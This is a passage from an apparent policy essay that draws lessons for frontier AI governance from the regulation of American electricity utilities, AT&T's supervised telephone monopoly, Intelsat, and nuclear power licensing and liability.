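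The price then usually stays the same until the next case. The delay between a change in the business and the regulator's response is called regulatory lag, and it can help or hurt investors. The table continues the example, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Revenue | Operating cost | Depreciation | Left for investors | Return on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs match the rate case | 430 | 300 | 50 | 80 | 8% |
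| Operating costs fall by 40 | 430 | 260 | 50 | 120 | 12% |
| Operating costs rise by 40 | 430 | 340 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| The commission refuses to count a quarter of the plant | 397.5 | 300 | 50 | 47.5 | 4.75% |

Electricity prices fell from about 1925 to 1970 as plants became larger and more efficient. Costs often fell before commissions reduced prices, so investors earned more than they needed. Customers still got cheaper power, and hardly anyone complained.

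In the 1970s fuel prices and interest rates jumped, and the delay in adjusting regulated prices began to hurt the companies. Customers organised against higher bills. Commissions refused some price increases and used "prudence reviews" to exclude plants they considered unwise investments from the costs that prices could cover. After 1975 utility shares traded below the book value of the companies' assets. By 1978 all but five states let companies pass on some fuel costs automatically, but overall prices still lagged behind costs.

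The bargain between utilities and regulators was easy to keep for fifty years mainly because costs were falling. Geddes concludes that the bargain was an illusion, but this overstates the problem, since private companies kept operating under the same commissions and their finances improved from 1985.

### The incentive to build too much

Rate-of-return regulation can also make a company wasteful, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson explained in 1962. If investors would supply capital for 6% a year but the commission allows a return of 8%, each extra $100 million of plant earns the owners $2 million a year after financing costs. If the company saves fuel instead, the commission passes the saving to customers at the next rate case. The company therefore profits from using more plant, even where extra fuel or labour would produce the same electricity more cheaply.

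The incentive disappears if the allowed return equals the cost of capital. If the allowed return is lower, each new plant loses money for the owners, and the company has reason to build too little. Lyon and Wilson point out that in the same model, raising the allowed return can also reduce building, because the company can charge closer to the monopoly price, so it sells less electricity and needs less plant. It still builds too much plant for the electricity it sells.

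The evidence is mixed. *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, by Rothwell and Eastman, reports that tests of the theory since 1974 had produced different results. Almost all of them used the return that companies earned as a stand-in for the return they were allowed, which biased the tests because utilities failed to earn their allowed return after 1974. More recently, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant (2024) found that coal plants have been retired more slowly in states that regulate electricity companies. This is consistent with utilities being reluctant to remove plants from their capital base, but states that kept regulation may also have had other reasons to protect coal.

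An AI regulator that guaranteed a return on data centres would create a similar temptation. A developer might buy more chips when a better algorithm would do the same work for less.

### Whether commissions lowered prices

*What Can Regulators Regulate?* (Stigler and Friedland, 1962) found no clear evidence for economists' long-held assumption that state commissions kept electricity cheap. It compared prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states had no commission, allowing for income, urban population, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices were less than 5% lower in regulated states, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

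The calculation contained a serious error. Sam Peltzman explained in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that regulated states were coded as 10 instead of 1, which made the effect look ten times too small. Using the wrong logarithm shrank it further. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The result was still statistically weak, but it no longer supported the conclusion that regulation made almost no difference.

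In 1978 Gregg Jarrell compared the states that began regulating between 1912 and 1917 with those that waited. Before regulation, the early states had prices 45% lower and profits 30% lower, after he allowed for differences in demand and costs. If legislators had wanted to protect customers from monopoly, the states with high prices should have acted first. Regulation was then associated with a 25% increase in prices and a 40% increase in profits. Jarrell concluded that the companies had sought regulation to escape competition, a case of capture from the start.

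Higher prices might also have been necessary to attract investment. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states with too little generating capacity tended to regulate early. John Neufeld found in 2008 that states with a lot of capacity per person also tended to, perhaps because their companies had more to lose to corrupt city councils. Both findings suggest that people expected commissions to protect investors, as Insull had promised.

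Lyon and Wilson tested whether state commissions increased investment. Companies should have built more if commissions gave investors better protection, but sold less electricity and built less if commissions protected monopoly. Using census data from 1902 to 1937, they estimated that the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937 without state regulation. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the method, and they found no clear effect in their simplest comparison. Nearly every state had a commission by the end of the period, which left few states without one for comparison.

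Commissions may also have changed as they aged. Troesken cites studies showing that between 1915 and 1940 commissions kept prices well below monopoly levels without ruining the companies. A study of 1962 prices found that commissions had reduced them by only 3%. Bernstein's life cycle of regulatory commissions would predict this decline in effectiveness.

### Partial competition and the California crisis

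Congress opened electricity generation to newcomers in 1978 by requiring utilities to buy power from certain small and renewable producers. *Economic Theories of Regulation* (2004) notes that the prices officials set to attract these producers turned out to exceed market prices by billions of dollars in total. Utilities were also charging customers for overbudget nuclear plants just as new gas turbines made electricity cheaper to produce, so large customers had good reason to want another supplier.

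A 1992 law let independent producers send power over other companies' transmission lines. It was based on the view that the lines were still a natural monopoly but power plants no longer were. Several states then let customers choose their electricity supplier.

California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. The state encouraged its large utilities to sell many of their power plants, made them buy electricity on a daily market, and froze most of the prices they could charge customers. In 2000 a drought reduced hydroelectric power, natural gas became more expensive, and traders at Enron and other companies exploited the market's rules. By December the wholesale price was more than ten times what it had been a year earlier. Utilities lost money on every sale, and some suppliers stopped trusting them to pay.

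California officials had deregulated the price at which utilities bought power but not the price at which they sold it. Blackouts followed, and the state began buying electricity itself in January 2001. Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in April, and in September regulators stopped customers from signing up with new suppliers. The state's role grew much larger during the crisis, but it never took over the utilities.

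### Why utilities keep changing hands

Troesken sees a cycle in this history. Gas and electricity moved from loose city franchises to strict city control, then to state commissions, and after 1978 back towards competition. Cities owned 43% of American water companies in 1890 and 68% in 1920, but in the 1970s and 1980s many were handing them back to private firms.

He argues that every arrangement becomes corrupt in its own way. Companies bribe councillors for franchises, politicians threaten companies with low prices, commissions grow close to the industry, and publicly owned utilities hire too many political supporters. The corruption worsens until voters no longer tolerate it. A new arrangement then breaks up the old relationships and works better for a while.

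New Orleans took over its private water company in 1908, expanded its pipe network and installed filters, and typhoid declined. Almost a century later, Argentina privatised city water companies whose spending on staff had left them unable to repair burst mains, and infant mortality fell by as much as 25%. Both changes improved public health, which Troesken takes as evidence that breaking up corrupt relationships mattered more than whether ownership was public or private.

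He doubts that technology explains the cycle, because gas and water changed hands without a breakthrough like the one in power generation, and governments deregulated airlines, trucking and banking at about the same time. He gives more weight to changing political beliefs but thinks people changed their minds because existing arrangements had failed. His account is plausible, but nobody has measured corruption over the whole period, so it is hard to show that corruption rose before each change and fell afterwards.

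José Gómez-Ibáñez's *Regulating Infrastructure* (2003) describes similar cycles abroad. Sri Lanka, for example, nationalised its private buses in 1958 and let private operators back in from 1979. Such cycles can occur without corruption, and they often start when governments hold fares or tariffs below cost. Private companies stop investing and service deteriorates, so the state takes over. The public company then needs subsidies the government can't afford, and private investors return.

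American state commissions dominated gas and electricity for about seventy years, and most still regulate local networks. Earlier arrangements were much shorter, and city control of prices lasted barely a decade in many places. City takeovers could take a long time, and about a third of those attempted in the early twentieth century ended up in court. A city could hold down a water company's prices, which reduced its value, and then offer to buy it. Porcaro describes much the same tactic in warning that the government might take control of Anthropic cheaply.

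### How well the comparison fits AI

Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that OpenAI sees a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He meant charging for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Charging by use doesn't make a company a public utility. Electricity companies also had to serve everyone in their area at prices they didn't choose, and Altman proposed neither obligation. Gizmodo suspects that he wants the government support that utilities receive. OpenAI executives had earlier suggested such support and then disowned the idea.

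Kim draws a different lesson from electricity and calls for public control of computing power, energy and data, modeled on the TVA. The R Street Institute rejects both public ownership and utility-style control. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes "to identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". The history of electricity partly supports that warning, although the corrected price figures suggest that new commissions could help customers.

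Electricity regulation depended on fixed territories. A commission could offer a company an area without competitors, which was valuable enough for the company to accept price control. No American official can offer an AI developer the same protection, since its customers can use a foreign service or run an open-weight model themselves. Although data centres are fixed in place, a developer can use one in Texas to serve customers in Wisconsin.

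Power plants also last for decades, so a rate case can take most of a year without doing much harm. AI models become outdated much sooner. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion training a model. If a regulator spreads the cost over ten years, customers will still be paying $400 million a year long after they have switched to a better one, but spreading it over one year would make them pay the full $4 billion in that year. The formula would work better for data centres, which last longer. Even in electricity, new technology helped to end city control and later opened generation to competition.

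Officials could easily measure what a utility sold. *Electric Lighting and Power Rates* (Erickson, 1914), by a Wisconsin commissioner, lists steady voltage and accurate meters among the marks of adequate service. Unlike kilowatt-hours, which are equally useful whoever produces them, tokens from one model may be worth far more than tokens from another. A developer facing a price limit could therefore quietly switch customers to a weaker model. A regulator also couldn't learn from token counts whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

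Utility customers lived and voted in the state whose commission set their bills, so they could punish politicians for high prices, as they did in the 1970s. An AI company's customers are spread around the world, and the people with the most to lose from its mistakes may not be customers. Local voters care strongly about data centres that raise their electricity bills, but that gives them little influence over which models a company trains.

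Ordinary power companies also gave the government little military reason to take them over. Politicians mostly wanted cheaper electricity, which they could get by regulating prices. Muscle Shoals was an exception. The government built it to supply explosives, and Congress kept it in public hands after the war. A frontier model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks is more like that plant than like a local utility.

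## Telephone and satellite networks: from supervised monopoly to competition

Electricity companies mostly bargained with one state at a time. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) resembled a frontier AI developer more closely, because it ran a national network, invented much of its own equipment and negotiated directly with the federal government. Its settlement with the government lasted from 1913 to 1984, though the two sides revised the terms several times.

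### The Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T's first telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies quickly entered the market. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that annual growth in telephone connections then rose from 6% to 20%. By 1902 more than half of towns with over 5,000 people had competing telephone companies, and by 1907 AT&T's market share had fallen to about half. Its profits fell too, and the bankers behind it installed a new president, Theodore Vail.

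Vail bought competitors or agreed with them to divide territory. This removed the competition that had held prices down, so he dropped AT&T's long-standing opposition to price regulation.

The independents complained that he was building a monopoly, and in December 1913 AT&T settled with the Justice Department. In the Kingsbury Commitment, named after the vice president who arranged it, AT&T promised to stop buying direct competitors, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect independents to its long-distance lines. In return it kept the companies it had already bought and avoided a break-up like Standard Oil's two years earlier. The settlement also eased the pressure for public ownership. Britain had nationalised its main telephone company in 1912, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted President Woodrow Wilson to do the same.

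AT&T became a supervised private monopoly later than Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That* suggests. The article describes it as one after 1913, but independents still had 45% of the market that year, and AT&T bought far fewer telephone lines in the next three years. The pressure to merge then came partly from the independents, which found it expensive to compete with AT&T street by street. From 1917 the Justice Department let AT&T buy a competitor if AT&T sold a similar number of lines elsewhere.

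### A year under the Post Office

In July 1918 Congress allowed President Wilson to take over the country's telephone and telegraph lines for the rest of the First World War. Officials had warned of spies and a telegraph strike. Wilson did so within days and put Burleson in charge.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson kept AT&T's managers and took Vail as an adviser. He guaranteed the company's dividend of $8 a share and agreed to cover its losses. He believed the country should have a single telephone system, so he told competing companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them.

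Burleson raised long-distance rates by 20%, increased local rates and added a fee for installing a telephone, although many people had expected public control to make calls cheaper. Courts in ten states blocked some of the increases until the Supreme Court overruled them. In April 1919 a strike spread through New England. The companies, their unions and the state regulators asked Congress to end federal control, which it did on 31 July 1919. The year's losses left the government owing AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

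Some officials had wanted to keep the network. A memorandum in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* values AT&T's system at about $1.2 billion and identifies the cost of buying it as the main public objection to permanent government ownership. But the law had limited federal control to wartime, and running the network had made the government responsible for wages, copper prices and customers' bills. AT&T ended the year with higher rates and a much lower risk of nationalisation.

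The arrangement had therefore recovered from a state takeover. A government that seized an AI developer in an emergency would also depend on the company's engineers, and voters would blame it for any failures. The government might still be slower to return the company, because a frontier model could be as useful against foreign rivals in peacetime as in war.

### Two sets of regulators

In 1921 AT&T and independent telephone companies persuaded Congress to exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. By 1934 AT&T had about 80% of the market.

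The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise calls between states. AT&T had to justify its interstate rates to the FCC, but the law also protected it from competitors, who needed the FCC's approval to build interstate lines. State commissions kept control of local service. Janson and Yoo think Burleson's year in charge helped produce this division, because the states had lost their power over prices once and didn't want to lose it again.

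Regulators used prices to spread the cost of the network. By the 1920s many state commissions set one price for a whole state, which favoured places that were expensive to serve. From the 1950s regulators also charged a growing part of the cost of local lines and exchanges to long-distance callers. Local bills stayed low, which pleased voters, and AT&T could argue that it needed its monopoly to keep them low. The system helped rural areas less than its supporters claimed. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, 39% of farms had telephones in 1920, but the share fell to 25% as rural lines deteriorated during the Great Depression.

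### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications and to license all its existing patents royalty-free. Without having to win a trial, the government opened up the work of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, and kept a rich monopoly out of the new computer industry.

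Bell's patents covered much more than telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on these patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. A 2017 version of the paper estimated that the decree increased inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, mostly from young and small companies. The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Inventors of telephone equipment could use Bell's patents for free but had few customers, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric.

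The best-known of these inventions is the transistor, which Bell Labs built in 1947. It is the electronic switch used in every modern computer. AT&T had sold licences for it since 1952, so the decree only made it cheaper to use. The 17% figure covers all the patents, so it doesn't show how much faster the transistor spread.

A similar rule for AI might require developers to license their older methods to everyone. Hospitals and small software companies could build on those methods, but the rule probably wouldn't reduce the developers' control of frontier AI.

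### How competitors got in

AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) traces the dispute over one attachment, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A federal appeals court ruled for the cup's maker in 1956. In its Carterfone decision of 1968, the FCC applied the same idea to a device that linked mobile radios to the telephone network. Customers could now connect other companies' equipment if it did not harm the network, which opened a market for telephones, answering machines and modems.

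Microwave radio, which sends calls through the air along a chain of towers, opened long-distance service to competition. As American Heritage explains, a company could now compete with AT&T without copying its enormous cable network. Microwave Communications Inc. (MCI) still needed the FCC's permission, and applied in 1963 to serve businesses between Chicago and St Louis. The FCC took until 1969 to agree. It thought it was allowing a specialised business service, but in the 1970s MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls as well. When the FCC tried to stop it, an appeals court sided with MCI.

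MCI started on a busy route between large cities, where AT&T's price was furthest above its cost. Uniform prices attract this kind of competitor. Suppose AT&T carries 90 million minutes of calls a year on busy routes at a cost of 10 cents a minute, and 10 million minutes on quiet routes at 60 cents. Its total cost is $15 million, so it breaks even by charging 15 cents a minute everywhere. A newcomer with costs of 12 cents a minute on the busy routes can charge 14 cents and make a profit, even though AT&T could carry the same calls for less.

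The table shows the uniform price AT&T would then need, if its costs fall in proportion to the traffic it loses.

| Busy-route traffic lost to the newcomer | Minutes AT&T still carries | AT&T's total cost | Uniform price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $15 million | 15 cents |
| One-third | 70 million | $12 million | about 17 cents |
| Two-thirds | 40 million | $9 million | 22.5 cents |
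| All | 10 million | $6 million | 60 cents |

Each price rise drives away more customers. AT&T could keep them by charging 10 cents on busy routes, but it would then have to charge 60 cents on quiet ones, which regulators were trying to prevent.

Competition wastes money in this example. If the newcomer takes two-thirds of the busy traffic, the country spends an extra $1.2 million a year on the same calls. If microwave towers had cut the newcomer's cost to 7 cents, the same shift would have saved $1.8 million. MCI's success therefore doesn't prove that its costs were lower than AT&T's, especially since it initially paid much less than AT&T towards the cost of local networks.

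Safety rules could create the same opening in AI if only some companies have to follow them. Suppose a licensed developer can provide a service for 10 cents, and testing and monitoring add 3 cents. An unlicensed company that spends 12 cents can undercut it despite being less efficient. The supervisor would have to bring the newcomer under the same rules, keep it out of the market or pay for the safety work from taxes.

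### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. It accused the company of using its local networks, which every long-distance caller needed, to obstruct competitors in long-distance service and equipment. The two sides settled in January 1982 and carried out the settlement on 1 January 1984.

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now sell computers. The government got local networks whose owners had no long-distance business to favour. State commissions kept supervising those networks as monopolies, so the old bargain survived where competitors still couldn't easily build a second set of wires.

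Some writers doubt that the break-up achieved much. Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, credits the later benefits to the opening of the market rather than to the antitrust case. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) finds no visible change in the industry's investment after 1984, whereas mobile telephones and broadband set off an investment boom. Few people foresaw the growth of mobile telephones. In 1980 the consultants McKinsey told AT&T that Americans would be using 900,000 of them in 2000, but the actual number was more than 109 million. Investment is only one measure, however, and the break-up may have lowered long-distance prices by making it easier for MCI and others to reach customers.

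### Whether costs or regulation kept the monopoly alive

The usual explanation for AT&T's long dominance is that telephone service was a natural monopoly until microwave radio changed its costs. Melugin instead blames government policy, as does Thierer, whose work she draws on. She thinks competition was thriving before the government intervened.

Janson and Yoo report that an operator at an early switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive cables between them. They also cite 1916 figures in which companies with more telephones spent more on each one. AT&T's long-distance network was little attraction, since 98% of calls from cities in 1900 went no further than 50 miles.

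This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Baumol's test compares one company with two companies serving the same customers. Even if a telephone cost more in Chicago than in a small town, a second set of wires through Chicago could still be a waste of money. Many businesses had to pay for two telephones to reach everyone, and some supported mergers for that reason. The independents, who had an obvious interest in escaping competition, told Congress in 1921 that companies might go bankrupt if they couldn't sell or combine. Janson and Yoo's claim that cities were expensive to serve is also hard to reconcile with their account of uniform prices, in which cities subsidised the countryside.

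Local telephone lines were probably cheaper to run as a single network for most of the period. Regulation did more to sustain the monopoly in long-distance service, where the technology for competition existed years before the FCC let MCI use it.

If costs sustained AT&T's monopoly, a supervised group of AI developers will stay small only while reaching the frontier is expensive, and a licence will give them little protection if that cost collapses. If regulation sustained it, officials could keep the group small for decades by turning newcomers away, even if customers would benefit from more choice. The rules for admitting a new developer would then matter more than the cost of training.

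On either explanation, AT&T's settlement lasted because telephone technology changed slowly and the FCC could decide who entered the market. The FCC took six years to decide MCI's first application, and AT&T's network changed little in that time. Frontier AI changes faster. The best-known language model at the end of 2020 was GPT-3, which was no longer a frontier system six years later. American officials also have no comparable control over who enters the AI market.

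### Intelsat

AT&T also planned a satellite network in 1960, mainly for calls between the United States and Europe. To score a victory over the Soviet Union, President Kennedy's administration wanted a system that would reach developing countries too, and it didn't want AT&T to own that system. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company owned half by communications companies and half by the general public. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites and used COMSAT as its manager.

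Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. Countries had votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, which meant winning over some Europeans. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their help the United States could go ahead without Europe.

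European governments accepted these terms because they couldn't yet build a competing system and because the Americans promised to renegotiate. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, removed COMSAT as manager by 1979 and set out a procedure for members to launch separate systems.

Competitors then arrived in stages. A Soviet system, Intersputnik, stayed small, but national satellites took some of Intelsat's business in the 1970s and regional ones took more in the 1980s. In the 1990s undersea fibre-optic cables took over its telephone calls between fixed points. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price, so when competition forced it to cut prices for rich countries, it had to cut them for poor countries too. The United States also had less reason to support it after the Cold War ended. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

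Forethought regards Intelsat's early years as proof that countries can share control of a valuable technology. Countries negotiated the agreement in two years, and the network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought accepts that AGI would matter more than Intelsat did to armed forces, which had their own satellites for secret messages. It also notes that the United States relies on allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, since the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Those allies could ask for better terms than the Europeans got in 1964, though the negotiations might take longer.

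Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions and technical data. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that a project with many members could hardly stop its technology from spreading, which might be reason enough not to start one. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founding countries, but that would offer the others much less than Intelsat did.

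Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes Intelsat as its starting point and adds that the project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellites lasted a little over a decade, and its members insisted on the right to build alternatives as soon as they could. An AGI project would need a much stronger way to keep members from leaving and outsiders from competing.

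## Nuclear energy: from state monopoly to licensed industry

Nuclear technology began inside the American government, unlike telephone service, which began as a private business that the government gradually came to supervise. The government built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War and did not admit private owners until 1954. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, quotes Anthropic's suggestion in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that rules for the most advanced AI may have to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance more than today's rules for software.

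### The monopoly and its partial end

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it the country's bomb plants and all its fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Private companies could not own a reactor or patent a weapon. Technical information about nuclear energy was secret as soon as someone thought of it, even if that person was a scientist working alone.

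The AEC still depended on companies to run its facilities. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and from 1949 AT&T managed the Sandia weapons laboratory without a fee. These contractors hired the engineers, but the government owned the sites and the bombs, and the president decided whether to use the bombs.

A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a private nuclear industry "an urgent national goal", in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, today's safety regulator. Companies could now own reactors if they had a licence from the AEC. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Weapons have remained with the state and its contractors.

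The technology made this division practical. The isotope that sustains the reaction makes up 3% to 5% of the uranium in a typical power reactor's fuel, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90%. A utility could therefore own a reactor without the means to make a bomb, and officials could concentrate on the few plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

### A limit on liability

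Few companies wanted to build reactors at their own risk. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. That year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance and capped liability to victims at the combined $560 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the cap helped attract private investment.

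The industry now pays for most of the cover itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors would have to contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a surcharge. The total available would be

$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

A company with a perfect safety record could therefore owe more than $150 million for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a good reason to care how other companies run their plants.

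The cap is still a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it. Its size is hard to estimate. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force, but Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found an error in the calculation and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. Congress meant the Act to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently for 40 years, as reported in Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

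*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that some scholars see nuclear liability law as a precedent for handling AI catastrophes. A shared fund would give AI developers a financial interest in one another's safety, but there are far fewer AI developers than nuclear operators to share the cost. To raise $15 billion, three developers would have to promise $5 billion each.

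### One agency for promotion and safety

The 1954 Act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes an agency that tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry. Critics thought this made the AEC a lax regulator. In hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems it was licensing.

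Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the AEC's other work to a separate research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

Amodei's AI plan could repeat the original mistake, because it would give CAISI the power to hold back dangerous models, and CAISI is part of a department whose main job is to help American business.

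### How a reactor gets a licence

Under the original system, a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island showed the danger for investors. Its owner finished it in 1984 at a cost of nearly $6 billion, but local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning and the plant never entered commercial service. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead, which settles most questions before construction. The process has five main stages:

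1. A manufacturer may ask the NRC to certify a standard design, which several plants can then use.
2. The future owner may obtain early approval for a site.
3. The owner applies for the combined licence. NRC staff review safety and environmental effects, an independent committee of experts examines the safety case, and the commissioners hold a hearing.
4. During construction, inspectors check that the plant passes tests listed in the licence. The owner cannot load fuel until it does.
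5. Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently and the agency can order it to shut down. A licence lasts 40 years, and the owner can apply to extend it by 20 years at a time.

The NRC's review usually takes several years. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 and received their licences in February 2012. The NRC certified NuScale's first small reactor design in January 2023, after a six-year wait. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Korsnick (2026), who heads the industry's lobbying group, told Congress that such changes were helping to modernise regulation.

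The applicant has to show that the reactor is safe. Engineers do this by listing the ways a plant can fail and estimating the probability of each. If a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and its backup does too, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent. The real risk is much higher if one flood can disable both pumps, as flooding did to the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The NRC uses a guideline of less than one case of serious core damage per reactor every 10,000 years. At exactly that rate, 95 reactors would have about one such accident a century.

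Belfield proposes a similar safety case before a large AI training run. AI developers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they have no components with known failure rates from which to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely much more on judgement than a nuclear regulator does.

### How utilities police one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A valve had stuck in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

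The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to make sure they learned from one another. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the reports confidential but reveals the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

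INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the utility's directors and blamed senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence over utilities depended largely on the NRC's power to punish them.

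AI developers would find this harder to copy. Most utilities of the 1980s had local monopolies, so an engineer could teach another company to run its plant more safely without his own employer losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and the details of a safety problem may show rivals how a developer trains its models. INPO also works in private, so it is a poor substitute for an inspector whose findings the public can read.

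### The safety record

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 the average plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO, stricter NRC rules and better equipment all arrived in the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Private profit doesn't seem to have undone the improvement, since economist Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not deteriorate when utilities sold reactors to companies whose earnings depended on market prices.

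Nuclear power also has a low death rate compared with other fuels. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, while coal has caused about 25, mostly through air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, but researchers disagree widely about how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill.

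Supervision has come close to failing. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner persuaded the agency to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the delay, even though the regulator had by then been independent of the industry's promoters for 27 years.

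### Who made reactors expensive

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for three decades. Demand for electricity had slowed, and building costs had become very hard to predict.

In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that costs rose because the NRC kept tightening its rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest during the delay. The timing of the increase complicates his account. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that inflation-adjusted costs nearly tripled among reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. The accident can't explain that rise, though the AEC was already tightening its rules.

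They also found that costs in South Korea roughly halved between 1971 and 2008, which suggests that regulated reactors need not become more expensive. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that the comparison left out interest costs and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures.

The most detailed engineering study, by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), traced more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The costs of regulation and management are hard to separate, however, because some supervisors were there to produce the records that regulators required.

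The Vogtle plant is evidence that the licensing review is not the only cause of delays and cost overruns. Licensing took four years, but the first new reactor did not enter service until 2023, and the project cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

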